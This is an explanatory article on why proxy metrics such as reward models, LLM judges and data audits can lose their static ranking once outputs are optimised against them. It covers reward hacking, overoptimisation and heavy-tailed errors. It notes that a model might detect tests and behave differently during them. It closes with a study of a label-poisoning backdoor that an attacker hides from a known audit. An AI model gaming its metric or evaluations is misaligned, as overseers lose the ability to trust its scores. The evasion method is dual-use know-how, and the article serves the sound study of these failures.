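# Proxy metrics for AI output quality under adversarial adaptation: why the best-ranked metric can become the worst

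## What is a proxy metric, and what does it mean for an agent to adapt to it?

A proxy metric is a score used in place of a quality that is harder to measure. AI developers use such scores at nearly every stage of their work. They train models with reward models, which learn from people's preferences how to score outputs. They grade a model's answers with an LLM judge, which is another language model, and check its code with automatic tests. Public leaderboards then rank the finished product. Developers usually choose a metric by checking how well each candidate agrees with trusted labels on a fixed set of outputs. The candidate that agrees best can turn out to be the worst choice once it is in use, because outputs are then produced to score well on it, which was not true of the outputs in the fixed set.

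Suppose a company runs a chatbot that answers questions about tax. An experienced accountant can tell a good answer from a bad one but needs twenty minutes for each, and the chatbot writes thousands a day. The company considers two cheaper, automated metrics that each grade answers from 1 to 5. Metric A is an LLM judge, and Metric B is a simpler program that compares the figures in an answer with official tables. The accountant grades a small sample, the company runs both metrics on the same sample, and it keeps the one whose grades agree better with the accountant's.

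The target quality is what the company cares about, which is whether answers are correct and useful. The accountant's grade is the closest anyone can get to it, though accountants sometimes make mistakes. A and B are proxy metrics, and comparing them is meta-evaluation, which means measuring how good a measure is. This is a static evaluation because the chatbot wrote the sampled answers without regard to either metric.

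### Three static measures

Five invented answers are enough to show the usual arithmetic.

| Answer | Accountant | Metric A | Metric B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Q | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| R | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| S | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| T | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the metric puts in the same order as the trusted grader. Five answers make ten pairs. Metric A misorders only P and Q, so its accuracy is 0.9. Metric B misorders three pairs (P and Q, P and R, S and T), so its accuracy is 0.7. Ordering each pair by coin toss would give 0.5 on average.

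Correlation also takes distances into account. For each answer, we multiply the metric's score minus its average by the accountant's grade minus its average. In this table the products add up to 9 for A and 6 for B. A perfect match would give 10, so the correlations are 0.9 and 0.6. Zero would mean no linear relation, and a negative number would mean that the metric tends to rise as the grade falls.

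AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) suits cases where the trusted label is either good or bad. It is the probability that a detector scores a random bad item as more suspect than a random good one, and 0.5 is again chance. Suppose the accountant would reject P and Q and accept the other three answers, and we treat a low metric score as a sign of a bad answer. Pairing each bad answer with each good one gives six pairs. Metric A scores the good answer higher in all six, so its AUROC is 1.0. Metric B scores the bad answer P above the good answer R but gets the other five pairs right, so its AUROC is 0.83.

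So A does best on every measure. But each of these numbers depends on the set of answers as well as the metric, so all of them may change with five different answers.

### How outputs come to depend on the metric

An adaptive agent is a model, developer or attacker whose outputs change in response to the metric. Four ways of adapting are common, and they differ considerably in how much they require of the agent.

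The mildest form of adaptation is selection among samples. The chatbot drafts several answers to a question and the company sends the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-n. The model itself does not change. If P to T were five drafts for the same customer, metric A would pick T, the accountant's favourite, and metric B would pick S, the runner-up, which would not do much harm. With five thousand drafts, though, the winner may be a rare kind of answer that did not appear in the accountant's sample.

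The developer can also train the model on the score, usually by reinforcement learning, adjusting its parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This changes what the model writes, whereas best-of-n only selects from answers the model would have written anyway.

In the third route, people adapt the model to the metric. For example, a developer tries ten versions of a model on a published test, ships the one that did best, and looks for training data that resembles the questions the others failed. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) describes the worry that researchers may overfit to a benchmark over time by building models that exploit quirks of its data. This can also happen by accident. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco) mentions OpenAI's disclosure, in its technical report on GPT-4, that several standard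 benchmarks had slipped into the training data.

Adaptation can also take the form of deliberate deception. Gasser and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed the car's performance while they ran. An AI developer could do the same, and a model might do it unprompted. Gasser and colleagues go further and claim that, with AI, there is no intermediate step between the evaluation and the model's adaptation to it. That seems too strong as a general claim. It fits cases where the score feeds back into training or selection, or where the model can see its score and try again, but taking a test once doesn't change a model with fixed parameters.

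Selection, training and tuning to a test do not require any intent to mislead. Best-of-n sorts candidates by score, and a developer who ships the top-scoring of ten versions may sincerely believe it is the best. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines Goodhart effects as cases where optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. In its basic set-up, a single actor keeps every option whose metric exceeds some threshold, which is enough to produce the effect without an opponent. The paper reserves the word "adversarial" for cases where a second agent has goals of its own. Other writers use it for any search that finds outputs a metric scores wrongly.

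How hard an agent optimises for a metric matters as much as the method it uses. Researchers call this optimisation pressure and measure it by the number of samples drawn, the number of queries made to the metric, or the distance from the starting model. Choosing the best of 4 samples applies light pressure, while choosing the best of 4,000 applies much more. An adaptive evaluation tests a metric on outputs from an agent that has used selection or training to score well on that same metric, at a stated level of pressure.

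### When adaptation counts as failure

A weaker correlation doesn't necessarily mean that training has gone wrong. The company might train its chatbot on metric A and get better answers than it started with, even if A's correlation with the accountant's judgments drops from 0.9 to 0.3.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a definition that ties the static and adaptive sides together. They begin from a base policy, meaning the system's behaviour before anyone optimises the proxy. Write M for the proxy's score and Q for the true one. Then M is an r-correlated proxy if

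r = E[ ((M − mean of M) / sd of M) × ((Q − mean of Q) / sd of Q) ] > 0,

where E is the average over situations and actions as the base policy encounters them, and the means and standard deviations (sd) come from the same distribution. This is the ordinary correlation from the table above, with the source of the data written into the definition. Reward hacking occurs when optimising M produces a policy whose true score is lower than the base policy's.

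One of their cases is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help regulate the flow among human drivers. The true aim is a short total commute. Average speed is a sensible proxy, because under ordinary human driving higher speeds go with shorter commutes. Optimising average speed by reinforcement learning broke this correlation and made commutes longer than under the base policy.

Requiring r > 0 excludes functions that nobody would call a proxy, such as the negative of the true reward, which gives bad results when optimised. The base policy sets a threshold, so that a merely mediocre result doesn't count as hacking. An older notion of an "unhackable" proxy was too strict to use, since only a rescaled copy of the true reward qualifies. At least some later work has adopted the correlation-based definition, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated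 Proxies* (2026) builds on it directly.

This definition is narrower than everyday usage in one respect. People commonly use "reward hacking" to mean earning a high score by any means other than doing the intended task, whether or not the overall result falls below the starting point. A related term, overoptimisation, refers to the stage where the proxy score keeps rising while the target quality falls. A system can be well into that stage and still be better than the base policy.

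The definition also allows M and Q to differ by any amount in situations that the base policy never reaches, so an r of 0.9 describes only the base policy's answers.

### Losing level and losing order

The discussion so far covers one proxy at a time, but the tax company has two to choose between, A and B. Here are two invented scenarios showing the pairwise accuracy of each. In both scenarios, the adapted outputs for A are those that an agent optimised to score well on A, and likewise for B.

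| | Fixed sample | Adapted outputs, first future | Adapted outputs, second future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Metric B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Both metrics get worse in both futures, and people often say in either case that the metrics "stopped working", but picking A was a mistake only in the second. In the first, the fixed sample exaggerated how good the metrics were, but A was still the right choice. The second future is an example of a ranking inversion, where A beats B in static evaluation but loses to it in adaptive evaluation.

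If only the level drops, the company can keep its choice and trust the numbers less. But if the order flips, the static evaluation has led the company to choose the worse option, A, and having the accountant grade another five thousand old answers would only make it surer of that choice. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, a 2023 article on scoring algorithms, reaches the related conclusion that statisticians who ignore the costs of manipulation choose a degree of penalisation for their models that is worse for society.

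The two adaptive figures come from different sets of answers, so they are less directly comparable than the static ones. A more direct test is to compare the accountant's grades for the answers the company ends up sending out under each metric. The two comparisons can disagree, because a metric can misorder many pairs and still rank a good answer first.

Loss of level is also harmful. If the company sends out every answer that scores 4 or more, it chose that threshold using the old answers, and many bad answers may now pass. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* makes a similar distinction between two uses of a benchmark, as a compass that shows which of two systems is better and as a certificate that a system is good enough. Its evidence that a benchmark can remain useful as a compass comes from ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. When researchers built a new test set in 2019, accuracy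 fell by eleven to fourteen percentage points, but the order of the models stayed almost the same. That test ranked models rather than metrics, and it used a new sample from the same task. Koyejo adds that the order can also change when some models are trained for the test more than others.

### Campbell, Goodhart and Strathern

The idea that using a measure spoils it is older than machine learning. The American psychologist Donald Campbell presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* in 1974 and published it in 1976. The published paper, reprinted as Campbell (2011), contains what is now called Campbell's law: the more a society uses a quantitative indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor.

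Campbell called the evidence "predominantly anecdotal", but his examples are good. In Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to specific items on the final test. They argued that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test, which suggests that tuning can be hard to distinguish from deception. In the Soviet Union, several indices summarised factory output fairly well until they became goals. Factories made the largest nails when their target was weight and the smallest when it was number. Campbell also compared Chicago's voting statistics with its census. People trusted the census more, and Campbell thought they were right, even though elaborate precautions protected the vote and hardly any protected the census. Votes had long decided who got jobs and money, so someone had always had a reason to corrupt the voting statistics.

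Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, reached the same idea independently. In July 1975, he told a conference in Sydney that a dependable pattern in past statistics "will tend to collapse" once someone uses it for control. A Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography identifies his conference paper as the first reference to Goodhart's law. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, treats the two discoveries as independent and credits Campbell with the earlier one.

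The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not from Goodhart or Campbell. It appears in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article about audit in British universities, and McIntyre (2000) notes that Strathern was following an earlier discussion by Keith Hoskin. Her version is more absolute than Goodhart's, which was that regularities tend to break down under pressure, with no mention of people gaming a target. None of the three formulations compares one measure with another.

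In a later account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls his sentence a humorous throwaway that rested on "some limited empirical observation" of monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. There are several ways to measure the money supply, and each country tended to choose the measure that had so far shown the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Some decline was to be expected after the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures that governments had chosen as targets.

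That looks a lot like a ranking inversion from fifty years ago, but it falls short of one because the other counts were not targets, which made the comparison uneven. Many of their relationships broke down too, though less badly. A count picked for its unusually stable past would also probably have looked less stable afterwards even if it had not been a target, because part of that stability was luck. The central banks never found out whether the runner-up would have been any more stable as the target.

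## Why can the better metric become the worse one?

Simple arithmetic shows how the second-ranked metric can be the better one to optimize. This can happen when the top-ranked metric has only a small flaw, of a kind that a fixed sample of outputs will often miss.

### Static value and adaptive value

Let y stand for an output, Q(y) for its quality and M(y) for the score that a metric gives it. Let D be the distribution of outputs that the chatbot writes before anyone optimises for a score. The static value of a metric is its average agreement with quality over D:

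S(M) = E over y from D [ agreement between M(y) and Q(y) ]

Correlation fits this form, and so does pairwise accuracy, with pairs of outputs in place of single ones.

Adaptive value requires an agent with a budget b, which could be a number of drafts, a length of training or an amount of effort. The budget determines which outputs the agent can reach. The agent produces the one with the highest score, and the adaptive value is the quality of that output:

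y\*(M, b) = the output with the highest M(y) among those within reach of budget b

V(M, b) = E[ Q( y\*(M, b) ) ]

For the tax company, V is the average grade that the accountant would give to the answers it ends up sending out.

S weights each output by how often the chatbot writes it, so an error on one output in a million hardly affects S. V depends only on the quality of the highest-scoring output the agent can reach. If that is the output with the error, V is the quality of that output, however accurate the metric is on the other 999,999. So S(A) > S(B) doesn't imply V(A, b) > V(B, b).

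It doesn't imply the opposite either, and there is an important case in which the two functions always agree. Suppose score and quality jointly follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and correlate at r. An answer that scores one standard deviation above the mean is then, on average, r standard deviations better than the mean. Write m(n) for the expected highest value among n independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.54 for ten draws and 3.24 for a thousand. Best-of-n then gives

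V(M, n) = r × m(n)

If A correlates with quality at 0.9 and B at 0.6, selecting by A improves on an average answer by 1.5 times as much as selecting by B, whether the company draws ten drafts or ten million. B can overtake A only if some assumption behind this calculation fails.

### Rare large errors

Suppose this description holds for 999 of every 1,000 answers. The remaining one is a bad answer, with a quality of −1, that happens to get the highest possible score from A. It might be laid out like an excellent answer but apply the wrong year's tax rates. B scores it like any other answer of that quality.

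The chance that n drafts contain no flawed answer is 0.999ⁿ. If they do contain one, a company that relies on A will send it. So

V(A, n) = 0.999ⁿ × 0.9 × m(n) − (1 − 0.999ⁿ)

B almost never puts a flawed answer first, so V(B, n) stays at about 0.6 × m(n).

| Drafts | Chance that A's winner is flawed | Average quality under A | Average quality under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.36 | 0.92 |
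| 100 | 10% | 1.95 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.44 | 1.94 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | −1.00 | 2.31 |

A's results peak at roughly 100 drafts and then decline, which is overoptimisation. The lines cross a little below 280 drafts, and B is the better choice from there on. Between those two points, using more drafts makes A's results worse, but A is still the better metric. The case meets the definition of reward hacking that Laidlaw and colleagues proposed only from about 1,400 drafts, where A's results drop below those of a randomly chosen answer.

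The accountant's sample is unlikely to reveal the problem. A validation set of 500 answers has a 61% chance of containing no flawed ones, and the company would need about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. Even catching one might not change the decision, because flawed answers appear in only 0.2% of pairs and so can lower A's pairwise accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. If A's top score is five standard deviations above its mean, they lower its correlation from 0.90 to 0.88, which is still far above B's. To notice the problem, somebody would have to examine the flawed answer and consider what happens when an agent searches for more like it.

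Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study the general case, in which the proxy score is true quality plus an error, and the flaw need not be a single lump at the top of the scale. They show that the outcome depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed variables is very large, usually one of them is enormous and the other is ordinary.

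Their main setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to maximise a reward model's score. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, in the hope of staying where the reward model is reliable. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the new probability P(x) of each output x with its old probability P₀(x):

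KL = sum over x of P(x) × log( P(x) / P₀(x) )

Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty gives no guarantee if the starting model's scores have a heavy tail. Their construction leaves most of the model's behaviour unchanged and shifts a small probability, c/t, onto outputs that score above a high threshold t. As t grows, the KL divergence shrinks towards zero, but the average score still rises by roughly c or more.

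For example, suppose the share of outputs scoring above t is 1/t³, and take t = 1,000. The starting model then produces such outputs once in a billion times. Raising that to once in a thousand increases the average score by more than 1, with a KL divergence from the starting model of about 0.013. If scores followed a standard normal distribution instead, outputs above 1,000 would be so improbable that the same change would require a KL divergence of about 500. With a heavy tail, then, a model can get a very high average score while 999 of every 1,000 answers are no better than before.

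The same paper has a second result that applies more directly to ranks. Suppose the company keeps only answers that score above a threshold, which it keeps raising, and the metric's error is independent of quality. If the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than that of quality, the average quality of the kept answers falls back to the average of all answers. If the error's tail is thinner than every exponential, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the kept answers grows without bound. So under these conditions, a metric with small but heavy-tailed errors can beat a metric with large normal errors in any static comparison, but must lose to it once the threshold is high enough.

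*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses the same sum of goal and discrepancy and reaches a stronger conclusion for one class of errors. When the discrepancy is normally distributed, the Goodhart effect is only very weak. When the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, score and goal correlate negatively among the top scores, so a higher-scoring output in this group tends to be worse.

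Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy tails, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by a chat model, then ran a search algorithm to find sequences that Starling would score especially highly. The scores for the written texts looked approximately normal, and the search found nothing extreme. Using its best find in 1% of answers would raise the average reward by only about 0.026, with a KL divergence of more than 13, which is a very small gain for so large a divergence. This is decent evidence against heavy tails in those two models, though there were more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible input sequences, and a stronger search might find extreme scores that this one missed.

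Light tails aren't enough on their own, because the reassuring theorems also require the error to be independent of quality. In the paper's counterexample, quality is standard normal, and the metric is exactly right except on answers within one standard deviation of the mean, where it adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. The metric is unbiased at every level of quality, and its errors are light-tailed. Yet a score of 6 almost always belongs to a mediocre answer with a large positive error, because answers whose true quality is 6 are far rarer. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the answers that pass goes to 0, the same as choosing at random.

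Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains a result in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). That paper found that true performance eventually falls as optimisation against a reward model continues, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues also allow that those reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) sets out to formalise the problem without assuming independence. That seems the right direction, since most metrics' errors are probably related to quality.

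### Cheap actions that raise the score

In the tax example, the chatbot already wrote flawed answers occasionally, so a large enough sample would have contained some. A metric can also be wrong about outputs that nobody has written yet because nobody had a reason to, and no amount of old data will reveal those errors.

Economists studied this problem in the context of pay long before reward models existed. An employer can't measure everything a worker contributes, so it pays for something measurable instead and has to choose which measure to use. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures by two properties. Risk is the noise in the measure, and distortion is the gap between what the measure encourages the worker to do and what would be valuable.

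Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, gives a compact version of the mathematics. A worker chooses how much effort to put into two actions, a₁ and a₂. The value to the employer and the performance measure depend on them in different proportions:

value = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + noise

measure = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂ + other noise

The worker receives a salary plus b times the measure, and effort costs ½a₁² + ½a₂². The best choice for the worker is a₁ = b × g₁ and a₂ = b × g₂. The f's have dropped out, so the worker's effort follows the measure's weights and takes no account of what the employer values. Solving for the bonus rate that maximises total value minus the cost of effort gives

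b\* = (length of f / length of g) × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the direction f = (f₁, f₂) and the direction g = (g₁, g₂). The cosine is 1 when the measure rewards actions in exactly the proportions that matter, and 0 when it rewards only irrelevant ones.

Now apply this to the chatbot. Let an answer's value be its substance, and let metric A be substance + 3 × polish, where polish means fluent wording and tidy formatting. Suppose that every answer in the accountant's sample had the same degree of polish, because nothing had ever led the chatbot to vary it. Across that sample A equals substance plus a constant, so its correlation with value is exactly 1. The direction of value is (1, 0) and the direction of the metric is (1, 3), so

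cos θ = 1/√(1² + 3²) = 1/√10 ≈ 0.32

An agent with one unit of effort (a₁² + a₂² = 1) that maximises A puts 0.95 into polish and 0.32 into substance. Suppose metric B is substance plus a lot of random noise, with a past correlation of only 0.6. An agent that maximises its expected score on B puts all its effort into substance, because polish doesn't raise that score. A has the higher past correlation, 1.0 to B's 0.6, but once agents adapt, they put only 0.32 into substance under A, compared with 1.0 under B. In Gibbons's pay model, the best bonus rate on A is only 0.1, and even then the contract produces a tenth of the surplus that an undistorted measure would.

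A performance measure can correlate highly with the true contribution and still be a bad one. Gibbons credits Baker with clearing up the persistent confusion on this point, and concludes that "alignment is more important than noise". For example, a division's accounting earnings may correlate closely with the firm's share price because the same business cycle moves both. Paying a manager on earnings would still encourage neglect of long-term work, which affects the share price but not this year's accounts.

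That conclusion needs a qualification when the agent adapts by selection. A worker choosing how hard to work can't see next year's noise, so the noise doesn't affect the choice. But a company that generates a thousand drafts and keeps the highest-scoring one selects for noise, because the top score is partly luck. B's noise therefore does little harm when a model learns from many scores averaged together, but much more under best-of-n. The ranking of two metrics can depend on the method of adaptation, even at the same nominal pressure.

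In Gibbons's version, effort on polish does not make work on substance any harder, so paying on A still brings a small improvement. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) makes the tasks draw on the same time and attention, which worsens the outcome. Its motivating case is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills that standardised tests cover.

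One result in that paper concerns a builder who renovates a house. Finishing on time is measurable, but care and attention to detail are not, and the job is worthless without some care. The builder will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how it is divided between speed and care. Any bonus for finishing on time, however small, then shifts all of the builder's attention to speed, and the job becomes worthless. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best linear contract here is a flat wage with no bonus, even if the builder is indifferent to risk. They also show that zero incentives can be best even when a perfectly reliable measure of the rewarded activity exists.

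For AI metrics, this means that optimising for a score can make outputs worse than before, even if the score measures its part of quality perfectly. The conclusion depends on the tasks being substitutes. If teaching basic skills also made it easier to teach higher-order thinking, rewarding the first would help the second, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's equations imply that incentives should then be stronger. Something similar may hold for a chatbot that learns to check its sums and becomes more careful in general. Gibbons mentions that a switch from salaries to piece rates clearly raised output at a firm that fitted car windscreens, and attributes this to the job being narrow and easy to monitor.

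The polish example has a single agent. When many agents submit work, differences in how well they can manipulate a metric do further damage. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, give each agent a natural action η, which is what it would do if nothing depended on the result, and a gaming ability γ. The observed data x follow

x = η + m × β × γ

where β is how strongly the decision depends on the data and m is how manipulable the data are. A search engine, for example, wants to learn a website's natural relevance, but the page it indexes also reflects how much effort the owner has put into optimising for search.

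In a static evaluation, β = 0 because nothing yet depends on the score, so x equals η and the data are perfect, whatever m is. Suppose η and γ are unrelated and vary equally. With m = 2, raising β to 1 lowers the correlation between x and η from 1 to 1/√5, or about 0.45. A noisier metric with a much smaller m would start with a lower correlation but end with a higher one. In *Muddled Information* (2019), the same two economists find that as the stakes rise, agents' actions reveal more about their gaming ability and less about their natural actions. They also find that showing the actions to additional observers can make them less informative for the existing ones, which is a concern for anyone who maintains a popular benchmark.

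Manipulation doesn't always destroy information. If every agent had the same gaming ability, all scores would rise by the same amount and their order would stay the same. Frankel and Kartik also point to a classic type of signalling model in which agents with more of the desired quality find it easier to raise their score. Everyone exaggerates in that model, but the observer can still infer each agent's quality exactly. Information is lost when agents' differences in gaming ability don't match their differences in quality.

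Some employers seem to look beyond correlation when they choose measures. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2004) studied the contracts of car-dealership managers, using two indicators of risk, two of distortion and one of potential manipulation. Firms appeared to base their main bonus on the best available measure by these properties, and to use other measures to balance the incentives it created. The study provides evidence of what firms choose, but little evidence of how well those choices worked.

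### Scores that guide the search

An agent also has to find a metric's errors, and a graded score can make this easier. For example, a bad answer might score very highly because it has ten particular features. If the score rises a little with each feature, an agent can try them one at a time, keep those that raise the score, and find this answer after ten trials. If the metric only reports pass or fail, and an answer needs all ten features to pass, an answer with nine features gets the same result as one with none. The agent may then have to try up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of present and absent features.

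The two metrics could agree equally well with the accountant on ordinary answers, but more often the fine-grained one will agree better because it distinguishes good answers from very good ones. It then ranks higher in static evaluation because of the same property that helps an agent move towards a flaw in the metric.

Coarse scores have another advantage under best-of-n. In the earlier example, the company could replace A's score with a pass mark two standard deviations above its mean, then send a randomly chosen draft from those that pass, or any draft if none do. This discards most of A's information, and the correlation with quality drops from about 0.9 to 0.31. With ten drafts, the average quality is only 0.39. With a thousand drafts, about 24 pass and typically only one of them is flawed, so the average quality is 2.00, compared with 1.94 for B and 0.44 for the full version of A. The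 pass mark is the least accurate of the three metrics on a fixed sample, but it gives the best results with a thousand drafts because it ignores differences at the top of A's scale, where A is least reliable.

Coarse scores also have drawbacks. They give an agent as little guidance towards real improvement as towards a flaw, and training slows when the score hardly varies between a model's drafts. The pass mark above offers protection when an answer is drawn at random from those that pass, but a model trained to pass may settle on whichever passing answer is easiest to produce. Thresholds can also be gamed in their own way. Gibbons notes that a worker who has already reached the hurdle for a bonus has no reason to continue, and mentions managers at Heinz, the food company, who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year. They delivered steady growth by adjusting the timing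 of shipments and paying in advance for services.

Frankel and Kartik's remedy instead keeps the score continuous and makes the decision depend on it less. In their example, a naive designer sets the score's weight, β, to 1, which is right for data that nobody has manipulated. Agents respond, the designer re-estimates, and the process might settle at β = 0.7, where the new data justify the weight in use. Frankel and Kartik prove that a still lower weight, say 0.6, gives more accurate decisions because it discourages manipulation and so improves the data. The designer has to commit to the lower weight, because the cleaner data would then justify a higher one, perhaps 0.75, and adopting it would encourage manipulation again.

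### Where the four Goodhart variants fit

Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart effects into four variants, and these match the causes above only in part.

Regressional Goodhart is the effect of selecting on a noisy measure. The top-scoring output tends to have an error in its favor, so its quality is lower than its score suggests. In a model with normal noise, selection still improves quality, but by less than the score implies. This is the r × m(n) case, where the metrics keep their order. Kwa and colleagues also model the score as the goal plus independent noise, but in their heavy-tailed result selection ends up giving no benefit at all, so whether selection improves quality depends on the shape of the noise.

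Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a region where the relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant separate two versions of it. In one, the metric was always a simplification that happened to work in the observed range. In the other, the world behaves differently beyond some boundary. For example, above a certain layer of the atmosphere, wind speed no longer follows its usual relation to height. The flawed tax answers are roughly a case of extremal Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate because the change can be abrupt.

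The polish example is causal Goodhart, in which someone intervenes on the metric through a route that bypasses the goal. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with answer length. If informative answers tend to be longer, a reward model may learn to use length as a sign of quality, and selecting for its score then produces longer answers that are no better. When a separate agent intervenes in response to an incentive, Manheim and Garrabrant call it a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them. In their simple model, the agent finds a cause of the metric that was unobserved or constant in the original data, which describes polish fairly well.

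Adversarial Goodhart, the variant with a second agent, describes who is using the other three mechanisms more than it describes a separate one. The forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the category is too broad to be very useful, and that it refers to agents while the others refer to statistics. Both objections seem fair when comparing metrics. An adversary matters here mainly because it can put all its effort into finding the worst error, whereas best-of-n would find one by chance. Gao and colleagues didn't expect their 2022 experiments to capture this, since the models were too weak to manipulate a proxy strategically, and they warned against extrapolating their results to models that could.

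The four variants classify the ways a metric and a goal can diverge. None of them covers how a score guides search. How fine-grained the score is affects how quickly an agent reaches the point where metric and goal diverge.

### When the order should survive

A static ranking is most clearly trustworthy in the case at the start, where the errors of both metrics are normal and independent of quality. The more accurate metric is then better at every number of drafts. If the errors are independent and light-tailed but not normal, these properties can guarantee that further selection keeps helping, but two metrics with differently shaped errors might still swap ranks under very heavy selection pressure.

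Weak selection pressure also preserves the metrics' ranking when the problem is a rare flaw. Whether the ranking holds depends on the number of drafts multiplied by the rate of flawed answers. With 10 drafts and a rate of 1 in 1,000, the product is 0.01 and A is still the better metric. If only 1 answer in 100,000 were flawed, the lines would cross near 30,000 drafts instead of 280. A company that always compares just four drafts can reasonably use the fixed sample to choose a metric, as long as the model writing the drafts stays the same.

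Weak pressure gives no such protection against actions that take little effort. An agent that maximises substance + 3 × polish puts three times as much effort into polish as into substance from the start, so B is ahead at any level of effort, and its lead grows as effort increases. The protection here comes from restricting what the agent can change. If the company picks among drafts that all have the same polish, A is still a perfect guide.

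Finally, the metrics can keep their ranking because they share the same flaws. Suppose B also gave its top score to the one bad answer in a thousand. With 1,000 drafts, A's average quality would still be 0.44, and B's would fall from 1.94 to 0.08. A would be the right choice, but neither metric would be much use. Shared flaws are plausible when two reward models learn from the same raters' preferences, or when two LLM judges come from the same family of models. So even when a study finds that the ranking held under pressure, every metric it compared may have failed.

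## Has a reversal of ranks been measured directly?

At least one controlled experiment, which compared audits of training data, has measured a reversal directly. Few studies can observe one, because that requires two metrics, a trusted check, and an agent that adapts to each metric. The evidence is patchier for metrics of output quality. Among image metrics, the one that agreed best with viewers also held up fairly well under attack. There are signs of a reversal in machine translation, but no firm test of it.

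### Audits that look for corrupted labels

Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tested defences against an attacker who supplies the labels for the CIFAR-10 training set, which holds 50,000 small pictures in ten classes. The attacker changes 1,500 labels, chosen so that a model trained on them learns a hidden rule to classify a dog as a cat when a faint wave pattern covers the picture. Without any defence, the model does this with 95% of such pictures, and its accuracy on ordinary pictures drops by only about three points.

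An audit gives every label a suspicion score, and the developer deletes the most suspect examples and trains on the rest. The score is a proxy for whether a label is false, which the developer doesn't know. The two audits compared here both start from DINOv2, a public model that converts each picture into a list of numbers without using the labels. Similar pictures get similar lists.

The neighbourhood audit finds the 20 pictures most similar to a given one and reports the share that carry a different label, so only 21 scores are possible. A picture labelled "cat" scores 0.9 if 18 of those 20 are labelled "dog" and 2 are labelled "cat". For each label, the prototype audit averages the lists of all pictures with that label to get a typical example. A picture's score is its similarity to the best-matching typical example minus its similarity to the one for its own label, which gives a much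 finer scale.

| Dog-to-cat attack | Prototype audit | Neighbourhood audit |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, ordinary attack | 0.951 | 0.967 |
| AUPRC, ordinary attack | 0.67 to 0.73 | 0.35 |
| Attack success after deletion and retraining, ordinary attack | 23% to 26% | 54% |
| Share found of the false labels that an attacker hid from the prototype audit | 1.4% | 58.5% |
| False labels that an attacker can hide from this audit | 579 | 5 |

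The ranges cover two variants of the prototype audit. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, averages precision (the share of flagged labels that are really false) as the developer flags more and more labels. Flagging at random would give an AUPRC of about 0.03.

Dey and Islam say the prototype audit wins every static comparison, but in their own results the neighbourhood audit has a slightly higher AUROC on this pair of classes. AUROC covers all 48,500 correct labels, most of which no developer would consider deleting. The prototype audit has a much higher AUPRC, which depends more on the top of the list, where the deletions happen. It also leaves a much safer model. A developer who had only the first three rows of the table would sensibly choose the prototype audit.

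The attacker then gets a copy of the audit's scoring code. The attacker picks the most useful of the labels worth changing, as long as their suspicion scores stay below a limit. When the attacker hides from the prototype audit this way, that audit finds 1.4% of the false labels, and the neighbourhood audit finds 58.5% of the same labels.

The attacker was hiding from only one of the audits, so comparing those two percentages is uneven. The last row of the table is fairer because it tests each audit against an attacker who targets it. At the same strictness, the attacker can find 579 changes that evade the prototype score but only 5 that evade the neighbourhood score. The original attack used 1,500 changes.

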